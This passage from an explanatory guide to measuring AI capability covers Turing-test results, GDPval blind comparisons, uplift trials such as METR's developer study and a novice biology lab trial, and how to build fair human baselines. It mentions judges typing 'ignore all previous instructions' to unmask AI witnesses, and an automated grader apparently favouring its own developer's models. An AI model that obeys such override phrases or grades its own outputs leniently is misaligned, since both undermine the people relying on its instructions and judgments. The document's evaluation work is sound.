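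The most accurate judges typed nonsense or tried commands such as "ignore all previous instructions", though perhaps better judges were more likely to try these tricks. Judges also tended to be right when they decided a witness was human because it didn't know something. A machine can therefore fail this test by knowing too much, which makes the test a strange measure of general ability.

### What a score above 50% means

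GPT-4.5's score of 73% means that judges found it more convincing than the real people. The two were still distinguishable, because reversing every judge's choice would have identified the machine 73% of the time.

Judges can only compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines talk. Jones and Bergen explain that a machine can beat real people by matching the judges' idea of a human more closely, or their idea of an AI less closely. Some judges picked ELIZA as the human because they didn't expect an AI to be so rude. Jones and Bergen add that some people seem more human than others, and that the human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old.

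The result can therefore change when the judges learn something, even if the model stays the same. *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) reports a three-party test in Finnish, where the model was expected to do worse than in English. Judges cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human in 23 verdicts, of which 2 were right, 15 were wrong and 6 were undecided. They would probably have done better if they had known how well models write slang.

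For a threshold about fraud or impersonation, this dependence on the judges is acceptable because real victims have the same false beliefs. The evaluator only needs judges who resemble the likely victims, and should repeat the test as people correct those beliefs. For the claim about the junior engineer, five minutes of small talk provides almost no evidence, even if behaviour can show understanding.

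### Longer and harder versions

More time hasn't helped judges much so far. In Jones and Bergen's replication, 205 people played 396 games of 15 minutes each, with a median of 22 messages per conversation. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time, Llama 56% and ELIZA 17%.

The Finnish games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. Of the judges, 17 identified the model (ChatGPT 5.2) correctly, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. But each judge asked only about five questions on average, so the questioning was slow and not very thorough. Also, 36 games are too few to detect a moderate difference.

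A harder test would use expert judges, although it isn't clear which experts. In 2023, Jones and Bergen found that people who knew more about language models were better at spotting them, but the later study found no consistent effect. Expertise in the role the machine is playing may matter more. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers in which the model got the slang and the facts right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Such gaps expose an impostor, but a system can lack these experiences and still give good advice about climbing.

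Judges could also practise the tricks that worked best in Jones and Bergen's study, get feedback after each game and earn money for correct answers. Jones and Bergen suggest experiments with practice and incentives because nobody knows whether people can learn to spot current models reliably.

A $20,000 bet between Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor specifies a much stricter test. Kurzweil wins if a computer passes by the end of 2029. Under the rules in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), three judges each interview the computer and three people for two hours apiece, a total of 24 hours. A committee chooses the judges and the people, who must be strangers to each other. Kurzweil and Kapor each sit on the committee or name a substitute, and those two members pick a third.

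The computer has to meet two conditions. At least two of the three judges must say that it is human, and it must do well when the judges rank all four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). Its median rank must equal or exceed the median rank of at least two of the three people. Suppose the judges rank the candidates like this:

| Candidate | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
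| Computer | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Person A | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Person B | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Person C | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The computer ties with Person B and beats Person C, so it meets the ranking condition. Without that condition, the computer could pass because lenient judges called all four candidates human.

The result still depends heavily on luck. If the judges couldn't tell the candidates apart and ranked them at random, the computer would meet the ranking condition only about 56% of the time. The rules require at least three trials in each session but don't specify how many the computer must pass. Kurzweil and Kapor should agree on that number before a close result.

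### Comparing finished work

To test a claim that an AI system can do a job, it makes more sense to judge its work than its conversation. OpenAI's test GDPval does this for office work. In *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP). Within each sector, they picked the occupations with the highest total earnings, considering only those where at least 60% of the work is digital. This gave 44 occupations, including software developers, nurses and lawyers.

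Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a report or spreadsheet. A task takes an expert about seven hours on average. Researchers usually report results on a public subset of 220 tasks, which has five per occupation, far too few for an employer who cares only about software developers.

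To grade a task, another professional from the same occupation reads the request and ranks two or more unlabelled pieces of work, which takes over an hour. In the original study, each model attempted every task three times, and three graders compared each attempt with the expert's work, for a total of 9 comparisons per task and 1,980 per model.

OpenAI's headline figure, the share of comparisons that a model "wins or ties", is easy to misread. A model that wins 35 comparisons out of 100, ties 30 and loses 35 does exactly as well as the experts in those comparisons, yet its headline score is 65%. Counting each tie as half a win would give 50%, which describes the result better.

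In 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons, so graders preferred the expert slightly more than half the time. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it reported win-or-tie rates of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Graders therefore preferred the expert to GPT-5.5 in 15.1% of comparisons. GPT-5.5 won more often than it lost, unless about 70% or more of its comparisons were ties.

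OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, its next major model, according to an October 2026 article in EconoTimes. Scores this high make it hard to tell new models apart. Patwardhan and colleagues suggest comparing new models with strong older ones instead of with people. That would still rank the models but would no longer show directly how they compare with human workers.

A preference also doesn't show whether either product is good enough to use. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review the comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, they most often judged its work acceptable but weaker. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic", a category that covered errors such as a wrong diagnosis. An employer should ask graders both which product they prefer and whether they would accept each one.

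GDPval's requests are also unusually complete. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut them to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. A junior engineer often has to work from requests that leave out such details.

GDPval's choice of occupations is also disputed. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue in *GDPx* that building a test from shares of GDP is a mistake, because they expect AI to earn most of its early revenue in a few fields such as chip design and cybersecurity. The best model scores 12% on their test of those fields. GDPval's selection suits questions about office work across the economy and theirs suits questions about the most demanding work, but neither replaces tasks from the employer's own log.

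### How style misleads judges

In 2023 many developers trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers, hoping to copy its abilities cheaply. Raters recruited online thought the copies were about as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues showed in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) that the copies had picked up ChatGPT's style and become better at following instructions, but had improved little on targeted tests of factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. The raters had missed large differences, probably because a confident, well-organised answer looks right to someone who doesn't check it.

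GDPval's graders are experts and spend much longer on each comparison, but appearance still affects their choices. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a prompt that told GPT-5 to check its files carefully, mostly for formatting faults, and the model's win rate rose by 5 percentage points. A client who wants a clean document would benefit from this change, but the higher win rate is little evidence that the analysis got better.

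Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, has its own test of office work that scores how files look separately from whether they meet the requirements. In July, a judge who went by looks would have picked GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced the best-looking files of any model but met 42% of the requirements on the graders' checklist, compared with 56% for Claude Fable 5.

Style can also reveal who did the work. GDPval removed model names from filenames but left the text unchanged. OpenAI's models often used long dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. *A moral Turing test* found that people agreed less with a moral argument if they believed an AI had written it, whether or not one had. A style that identifies the model can therefore lower its score, even though polish can raise it.

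### Controls that help

The simplest control is to make the products look alike. The employer could put every bug fix and its explanation into the same template and limit their length. In the Finnish test, Segersven and Henttonen told the model to match the length of the person's answers. They acknowledge that this instruction may have made the imitation easier, but without it judges might have spotted the model by length alone.

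Reviewers should also check the substance of finished work before they compare it. They should run the code for a bug fix, and check the figures in a report against a list of required facts written before anyone sees the work.

Planted examples show whether reviewers are paying attention to the right things, as ELIZA did for Jones and Bergen. The employer could include 20 pairs in which one fix is neatly written but broken and the other is plain but correct. If reviewers prefer the broken fix in 7 of them, their other verdicts are too unreliable for a hiring decision.

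Some pairs should compare one person's work with another's. These pairs show how much reviewers disagree, and how often they call a tie between people of similar skill, and therefore what "wins or ties" score an equally good system would get. On GDPval, two graders of the same product agreed 71% of the time, with half credit when only one called a tie. Graders choosing by coin toss would agree 50% of the time. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with human graders 66% of the time, but was less reliable on work by OpenAI's own stronger models, perhaps because models tend to favour their own answers.

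After giving a verdict, each reviewer should guess which product came from the AI. If the guesses are right about half the time, the blinding worked. If they are right 80% of the time, the employer should check whether the system did worse when reviewers recognised it. A reviewer may guess "AI" because the work is bad, so a gap wouldn't prove bias. To test for bias, the employer can give two groups of reviewers the same fixes, tell one group that a person wrote them and the other that an AI did, and compare how many each group accepts.

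## Measuring what people can do with the model's help

Blind comparisons show how good a system's own work is. Many safety thresholds instead concern uplift, such as whether the system enables a novice to carry out a dangerous procedure. In an uplift trial, researchers measure this directly by giving the model to some people but not others, setting everyone the same task, and comparing the results.

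As a harmless example, suppose the employer wants to know whether a model enables office staff with no programming training to fix bugs.

### Designing the trial

The participants should be the people named in the target, here office staff who can't program. Safety researchers can't recruit real attackers, so they use students or professionals as stand-ins. After interviewing 16 researchers who run uplift trials, Paskov, Wei and colleagues warn in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) that the stand-ins' motives and constraints differ from an attacker's.

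The control group, which doesn't get the model, should have whatever its members would otherwise use. That used to mean internet search, but many office workers now have a chatbot too. If the employer bans all AI from the control group, the trial measures the value of AI in general, whereas allowing last year's model measures what the new one adds. Some thresholds specify a baseline, such as the best models of 2023 in Anthropic's.

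A computer then assigns people to the two groups at random. If people chose their own group, the keenest might choose the one with the model, and they might have done better even without it.

Before the trial starts, the employer decides what counts as success, such as a fix that the software's maintainers accept within four weeks. The maintainers shouldn't know which participants had the model, but the participants themselves will know, and their expectations may affect how they work.

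A very short trial gives people no time to learn how to use the model. In a long one, the two groups may swap tips, people in the control group may secretly use AI, and the developer may update the model partway through. The researchers Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested locked-down laptops, separate schedules and fixed versions of the model. They also suggested an amnesty at the end, when participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty.

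Suppose that 4 of 40 people succeed with the model and 2 of 40 without it. The success rates are 10% and 5%, so the ratio is 2 and the difference is 5 percentage points. The usual 95% interval for a ratio uses its logarithm:

ln 2 ± 1.96 × √(1/4 − 1/40 + 1/2 − 1/40) = 0.69 ± 1.64

Converted back to a ratio, the interval runs from 0.39 to 10.3. A ratio of 1, which would mean no effect, is well inside that range. The data are consistent with anything from a 60% cut in people's chances of success to a tenfold increase. If 40 of 400 people had succeeded with the model and 20 of 400 without it, the ratio would still be 2, but the interval would run from 1.2 to 3.4, which excludes 1.

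The employer should report the difference as well as the ratio. A ratio of 2 could describe a rise in the success rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, or from 40% to 80%.

### METR's trial with software developers

Researchers can also randomise tasks instead of people. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) did this at METR with 16 developers in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The developers listed 246 real tasks from large public software projects they had worked on for five years on average. They predicted how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that task. Each developer did some tasks with AI allowed and some with it forbidden, so differences in skill between developers mattered less.

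Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The table applies this estimate to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

In the raw data, tasks with AI took 34% longer, but the AI group happened to get slightly harder tasks. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with forecasts that developers had made before tasks were randomly assigned to the groups. The forecasts were fairly accurate about which tasks would take longest, and were wrong mainly about AI's effect.

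The result also depended on the choice of outcome. Developers wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour of work when they could use AI, so a trial that measured productivity by lines of code would have found a large gain from the same work.

Screen recordings showed that developers with AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also had to write prompts, wait and check the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues think AI had little to add because the developers knew these large, complex projects so well, and caution that it might speed up work on small or unfamiliar ones.

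METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial. The returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR (2026) considers these results unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while AI agents ran, which made it hard to tell how long a task took.

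A trial can miss most of the benefit of AI if developers withhold the tasks where it helps most. For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 5% of the time on seven and 60% on the other three. If she withholds those three, the trial measures a saving of 5% instead of the 21.5% average across all ten. METR estimated an overall speed-up of about 6%, but thinks its estimates are probably too low because of this effect. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* estimates about 20% after allowing for differences between tasks and developers, but it deliberately uses assumptions that favour large gains.

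METR could make each developer use AI for every task or for none, so that nobody has a reason to withhold particular tasks, but even more developers might then refuse to join. It could also set the tasks itself, which would make them less like the developers' normal work. According to Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, developers' preference for using AI had become strong enough by July 2026 to prevent a trial.

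### Why self-reported gains mislead

The developers in the first trial believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, and their estimates were off by about 40 percentage points. This is a strong reason not to treat a staff survey as a measurement of uplift. The gap comes from 16 people using early-2025 tools, so it doesn't justify subtracting 40 points from every survey.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. Their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimate of how much more valuable it made their work was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question's wording. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, though the project barely needed one.

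METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR recommends that companies running such surveys ask about value instead of speed, and prioritize asking managers or productivity researchers over the workers themselves.

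Records of people's actual work avoid some of these problems. METR (2026) had a language model read 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members using a coding agent and estimate how long the work would have taken without the agent. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of 1.5 to a factor of 13. METR treats these figures as a rough upper limit on the true productivity gain, which is probably much lower.

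Kwa instead starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in spring 2026 as in 2021–24. In a standard economic model, if researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, their output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. If AI writes 1.83 times as many lines for the same job, the factor falls to √(8/1.83), or about 2.1. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

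The model assumes that people divide their time sensibly, but Kwa admits that people may write extra code because it has become fun. Progress also depends on computing power, so making researchers 2.8 times as productive might make research only about 1.8 times as fast, which is less than the doubling in Anthropic's threshold.

### A trial of novices in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test of whether language models help novices with practical biology. The 153 participants had no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, and all received four hours of training in using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from three companies, and 76 to use the internet alone.

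The trial ran for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. Firewalls blocked AI for the control group, and the assessors didn't know which group had produced each sample. Four people in the control group later admitted using AI occasionally, but excluding them didn't change the conclusions.

The preregistered main outcome was completing three core laboratory tasks. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

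This null result (no statistically significant effect) doesn't show that the models were useless. The models might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or multiplied it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

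The trial is more informative on the other scale. A standard calculation puts the difference in success rates between about 10 percentage points worse and 7 points better with the models. This result would be inconclusive if the threshold were a doubling of novices' success rate. If the threshold were that most novices succeed with the model's help, the models fell well short under these conditions, because the upper end of the interval for the assisted group's success rate is only about 13%.

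That was lower than most experts expected. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people, including subject experts and forecasters with strong track records, to predict the results. Their median forecast was 12% without models and 27% with them. The trial makes the forecast gain of 15 percentage points look very unlikely, but it can't rule out the forecast ratio of 2.25 (27% divided by 12%).

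Over the eight weeks, participants without the models became more confident that models would have helped them, while participants with the models became less confident that the models had helped.

Some signs pointed to a modest benefit. People with models were more likely to complete each step than people without them on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. These results aren't independent, because the same people went through one step after another. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the data.

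### Written tests, practical work and skilled users

Novices did far better with models when the work was entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people up to 13 hours for hard biology problems. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87) as those with only the internet. A novice can copy a model's written answer without understanding it, but still has to carry out a laboratory procedure by hand. In the laboratory trial, both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model.

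The two trials differed in other ways, though. Zhang and colleagues had only 57 participants, and 10 of them alternated between working with and without models in a fixed rather than random order.

Lack of manual skill doesn't explain all the failures in the laboratory either. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) examined participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the model group as passing a planning step that required no laboratory skill. According to their notebooks, only 29 had used a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. The models had often given bad advice, including several mistakes that 2026 models no longer make.

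The UK's AI Security Institute has reported larger effects. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, non-experts were almost five times as likely to write feasible experimental plans with AI as with the internet alone. That result covers only planning, but the institute also says that novices in its internal studies have succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help.

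An uplift trial measures the model and its users together, so a trial with weak users can understate what the model makes possible. In the computer-based trial, models working alone often outscored the novices who were using them. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image, though a photo might have helped a model identify errors. But on the one task where Hong and colleagues checked, people who used the models more were not clearly more successful, so practice might not have helped much.

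An evaluator worried about misuse could add a group of novices who are already good at using AI. This still wouldn't cover thresholds about expert teams, who are harder to recruit and whose original research is harder to score. In cybersecurity, RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a 157-person randomised trial designed to study lower-skilled attackers, so its results also can't show how much AI helps experts.

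### How quickly results date

Four leading models came out during the eight weeks of the laboratory trial. Participants got access to two of them before it ended, one with only four days left. By the time the researchers published their results in February 2026, the models they had tested were no longer the best available. Users also get better at working with AI, and the tools available to a control group improve. A null result from 2025 is therefore weak evidence about a model released in late 2026.

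Companies typically have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, which is too short for a trial like this. In METR (2026), one of the trial's researchers proposes running a large trial about every six months and using the results to check the quicker tests that companies run on each model. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, but most of that went to fixed costs, so testing another model with the same participants would add little to the total. The proposal covers only releases that a company can partly reverse by tightening safeguards later, which isn't possible once anyone can download the model.

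## Building a fair human comparison

To call a system "human-level", an evaluator has to compare people with the system itself, not with other people using it. This requires a human baseline, the measured performance of a defined group of people on the same test.

Many published human baselines are too weak for a fair comparison with AI, and some tests have no baseline. In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 baselines using a checklist based on their recommendations for designing, running and reporting them. They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and AI reliably. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 101 papers that introduce tests made up of questions about images. They found that 52 had no human baseline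 and another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants.

If the human baseline is bad, the comparison can't show whether the AI system or people perform better. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) found no real evidence that the language models of the time were superhuman, but also no basis for claiming that people were still better.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

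In March 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, the licensing exam for American lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of test takers. The body that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles, and the figure seems to have come from an unofficial comparison with people who took the Illinois exam in February. Most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July.

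Eric Martínez, then a PhD student at MIT, worked out where the same score would fall in other groups and published the results in 2024.

| Comparison group | Percentile, whole exam | Percentile, essays only |
|---|---|---|
| February takers | about 90th | 69th |
| July takers | 68th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 42nd |
| First-time takers who passed | 48th | 15th |

The last two rows are estimates. Martínez assumed that scores follow a bell curve and inferred its width from published data such as pass rates.

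The last row is so much lower because it counts only people who passed. GPT-4 scored well above the usual pass mark, so it outscored everyone who failed. It beat 62 of every 100 first-time takers. If 28 of those 100 failed, it beat 62 − 28 = 34 of the 72 who passed, or 47%.

Which row of the table to use depends on the claim. The claim that GPT-4 does better than most qualified lawyers should be checked against the last row, which doesn't support it. The researchers who ran the original test reject Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, but both sides agree that GPT-4 passed.

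Two weaknesses affect every row. The researchers graded the essays without the official scoring guide or training as bar examiners. If they were 9 points too generous, GPT-4's essays would fall from the 42nd percentile of first-time takers to the 24th. Candidates also have little reason to aim far above a pass, so a high percentile partly reflects how hard the candidates tried.

### Choosing the people

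The employer's comparison group is its first-year engineers. The company's log contains only tasks that the engineers completed, so their success rate on it is 100%. To find out how often they succeed at the first attempt, the employer has to give the tasks to engineers who haven't seen them. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a 2025 mathematics contest, held to produce a human baseline, in which the organisers dropped a question because a contestant had written it.

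The employer should pick engineers at random, since volunteers may be keener or have more free time than the rest. It should also spread the work across many engineers. Thirty engineers doing 4 tasks each and three engineers doing 40 each both produce 120 attempts, but in the second case one unusually weak engineer would account for a third of the results.

If the claim is about experts, the evaluator has to check that the participants are experts in the subject being tested. *SciPredict* (2026), which asks models to predict the results of scientific experiments, matched each person to questions in their own subfield. About 74% of its participants had doctorates and nearly 8% had only a bachelor's degree, so its "expert" score averages people with quite different training. The people involved differ even more between tests. Members of the public played ARC-AGI's games, while working professionals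 graded GDPval.

Even a qualified comparison group can set a low standard. Collins (2024), in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, looked at data from a 2023 study that compared ChatGPT with doctors answering medical questions on Reddit. Raters judged 78% of ChatGPT's answers good or very good, compared with 22% of the doctors'. The doctors' answers averaged 52 words and ChatGPT's 211, and one doctor simply told a worried reader to "stop googling". The study shows that ChatGPT wrote better answers than doctors posting casually online, but not that it gives better advice than a doctor in a clinic.

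The opposite mistake is to compare a machine with an imaginary person who never gets tired or makes an error. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls this bias "anthropofabulation". For the employer, the relevant engineers are the ones it actually hires, including the mediocre ones.

### Preparation, pay, time and tools

Evaluators usually adjust a system's software and prompts before a test, so for a fair comparison people need a chance to prepare too. For *TasteVal*, a test of how well models design machine-learning experiments, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) paid each of their 24 experts to read about the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. They told the experts only roughly what the problem would be, so that nobody could solve it in advance.

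People should get the same instructions as the model. *GAIN* (2026), which tests workplace decisions, gave people the model's prompt word for word and changed only the way they entered their answers. It also included dummy questions that stated which option to choose, to catch anyone who wasn't reading.

Pay affects how hard people try, and badly designed pay can distort the results. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR paid participants bonuses for finishing tasks and for finishing faster than others, and recorded their screens and audio to deter cheating. One of the task writers argues in *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* that these incentives encouraged people to drop tasks when they got stuck, and that most attempts in effect ended at eight hours.

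Cutting off human attempts after a fixed time makes tasks look shorter, because METR averages only the times of successful attempts. Suppose three people would need 6, 10 and 14 hours. The geometric mean of their times is 9.4 hours. If everyone has to stop after eight hours, only the first person succeeds and the task counts as 6 hours. An evaluator who can't afford a longer limit should at least report how many people ran out of time.

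Deciding which tools participants may use is harder now that so many people work with AI. Epoch AI restricted its use, as did Jaffe and Sherburn, which makes sense if the claim is that a system matches an unaided expert. But the employer is deciding whether to freeze hiring, and its first-year engineers use AI every day. A system that matches an engineer without AI may still be much worse than an engineer with it, so the employer should let the engineers use their normal tools. If it also wants to know whether the system matches unaided people, it needs a second group that works without AI, and it should check for secret AI use. METR discarded attempts in which people had used banned AI tools.

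### One attempt or many, one person or a team

A fair comparison also gives humans and the AI the same number of attempts. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, an opinion article about the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the mathematician Emily Riehl notes that AI models often write several solutions and submit the one they rate highest. Riehl compares this to several students working separately and handing in their best answer. The advantage can be large. A student with a 40% chance of solving a problem in one attempt has a 1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 92% chance of solving it at least once in five independent attempts, though she would still have to recognise which attempt was right.

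If the system will make several attempts at each task on the job, the evaluator can allow this in the test, but should count the attempts together as one try and charge their full cost to the budget. The employer's rule does both by allowing one submission and $100 of computing per task.

Whether an AI system outperforms humans can depend on how the human results are combined. In Epoch AI's contest, about 40 strong mathematics students and specialists formed eight teams and had four and a half hours to answer 23 questions, with internet access. The average team solved 19% of the questions, the best team solved about 26%, and the teams combined solved 35%, counting every question that at least one team got right. OpenAI's o4-mini, a strong model in early 2025 that newer models have since overtaken, solved 22%, which was more than the average team but less than the best team and far less than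 the teams combined.

The gap between 22% and 19% is less than one question, so even the first result is close to a tie. Epoch AI considers the 19% too low, because no team had specialists in all four advanced subjects, and the 35% too high, because it compares eight human attempts with one attempt by the model.

"Better than the best human" is an especially ambiguous claim because the best score depends on how many people take the test. If scores follow a bell curve with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, the best of 2 people will score about 66 on average, the best of 10 about 75, and the best of 100 about 85. Burnell and colleagues prefer the 99th percentile to the top score because the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate. Jaffe and Sherburn use the best human attempt on each task, but with 24 experts and eight tasks, that is the best of about three attempts. A model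 that beats that attempt has outperformed a good expert, but perhaps not the best in the field.

An average or borderline engineer is the right comparison for the claim about the junior engineer. If the threshold is replacing a research group, the evaluator should test a team, since colleagues can catch each other's mistakes and fill gaps in each other's knowledge.

### Fairness to both sides

Even when the human participants are well chosen, the way a test presents the problem can favour one side. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows a remedy from psychologists who study infants and animals. A baby who drops a toy may understand gravity but have poor control of her hands. Similarly, a machine and a person may behave differently because of superficial limits on what they can take in or how they can answer. Firestone suggests putting human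 limits on the machine, putting the machine's limits on people, or, where neither is sensible, giving each side a version of the task that suits it.

One of Firestone's cases is a test that put the machine at a disadvantage. Researchers showed people and image-recognition software small patches of photographs. People could recognise an aeroplane from a patch showing the cockpit and a wheel, but their accuracy collapsed when the patch got slightly smaller. The software's accuracy declined gradually, so the researchers concluded that it recognised objects in a fundamentally different way. But they had picked the patches through experiments on people. When another group picked patches to suit the software, its accuracy collapsed in the same way.

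In another case, the limits were on the human side. Tiny changes to a photograph can make software mistake a cat for a dog while people notice nothing. The changes may never reach people, who see the image on a screen through imperfect eyes, while the software receives every detail of the file. The different responses therefore don't prove, as some researchers thought, that machines process images very differently from people. Researchers then designed changes that fooled software even when the image first passed through a simulated retina. The altered cats had doglike features, and people who saw them briefly also called them dogs.

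Some differences between people and AI systems remain even when the comparison is fair. Firestone gives the example of a 2018 experiment in which nine image-recognition networks could barely tell whether two shapes were the same. People find this trivial, and they had no advantage in what they could see or how they could answer.

Kang and colleagues measured how much such details matter for newer models. They asked people 960 two-choice questions about images, and varied how long people saw each image and whether they read the question first.

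| Viewing conditions | Human accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.08 seconds, question afterwards | 67% |
| 0.08 seconds, question first | 69% |
| Unlimited time, question afterwards | 76% |
| Unlimited time, question first | 81% |

Of 20 models, 13 beat the people in the first row and only 6 beat the people in the last. Only one of the 101 papers that Kang and colleagues examined mentioned a time limit. They recommend the conditions in the last row as the standard because those conditions most resemble how models take these tests.

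Even then, people did badly on V\*, a test of finding small details in large images. They scored 61%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, while the test's creators had reported a human score of 99%. Kang and colleagues showed images at a fixed size, so some details may have been too small to see. They advise letting people zoom in or stating that the screen limited the human score.

Equal limits do not suit every decision, though. Removing superficial advantages makes sense for Firestone, who wants to know whether people and machines have similar underlying abilities. But the employer wants to know who will do the work better, so it should test each side under the conditions they would have on the job. If the system can read the whole code base in a minute, that is a real advantage at work, and the employer has no reason to slow it down.

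### What to report

Readers can judge a comparison only if they know these choices. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them, what resources they had, and how their test differed from the model's. A developer without a human baseline should explain why one is inappropriate or infeasible. Kang and colleagues would also report the answer format, because people in their study scored 16 to 21 points lower when they chose from the original, usually longer, lists of answers. They would also report how often participants agreed with each other.

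### What expert baselines cost

Long tasks make a human comparison expensive. If two experts attempt each of 50 tasks, and each task takes 32 hours (four working days), the comparison requires 2 × 50 × 32 = 3,200 hours of expert time.

Some attempts will be unusable. METR kept 286 of roughly 460 attempts, or 62%, after removing failures, attempts with problems, and attempts at tasks it wasn't using. At that rate, 100 usable attempts would require about 161 in total. The table assumes that unusable attempts take as long as usable ones. It prices time at $119 an hour, the rate Jaffe and Sherburn used for their experts, and at $150 an hour, the rate METR has assumed for skilled AI research work.

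| | Hours | At $119 an hour | At $150 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every attempt is usable | 3,200 | $381,000 | $480,000 |
| 62% of attempts are usable | about 5,150 | $613,000 | $773,000 |

Recruitment, supervision, bonuses and computing could push the total past $1 million. Recruiting people may be harder than raising the money, because anyone good enough to provide the baseline probably already has a demanding job.

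The models are far cheaper than human experts. In TasteVal, an expert's attempt cost $9,123 on average, including computing, while an attempt by Claude Opus 5.5 cost $282. The same money would have paid for about 32 attempts by the model or much more reasoning time, so a comparison at equal cost might favour the model even more.

An evaluator can save money by testing people on a random sample of the tasks and asking experts to estimate the times for the rest. The sample then shows how far off the estimates are. It has to be random, because if people attempt only the shorter tasks, the evaluator can't check the estimates for the longest ones. The same baseline can also be used to evaluate many models. Jaffe and Sherburn used theirs for 20, and they keep the tasks secret so that it stays useful.

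### When models exceed the available experts

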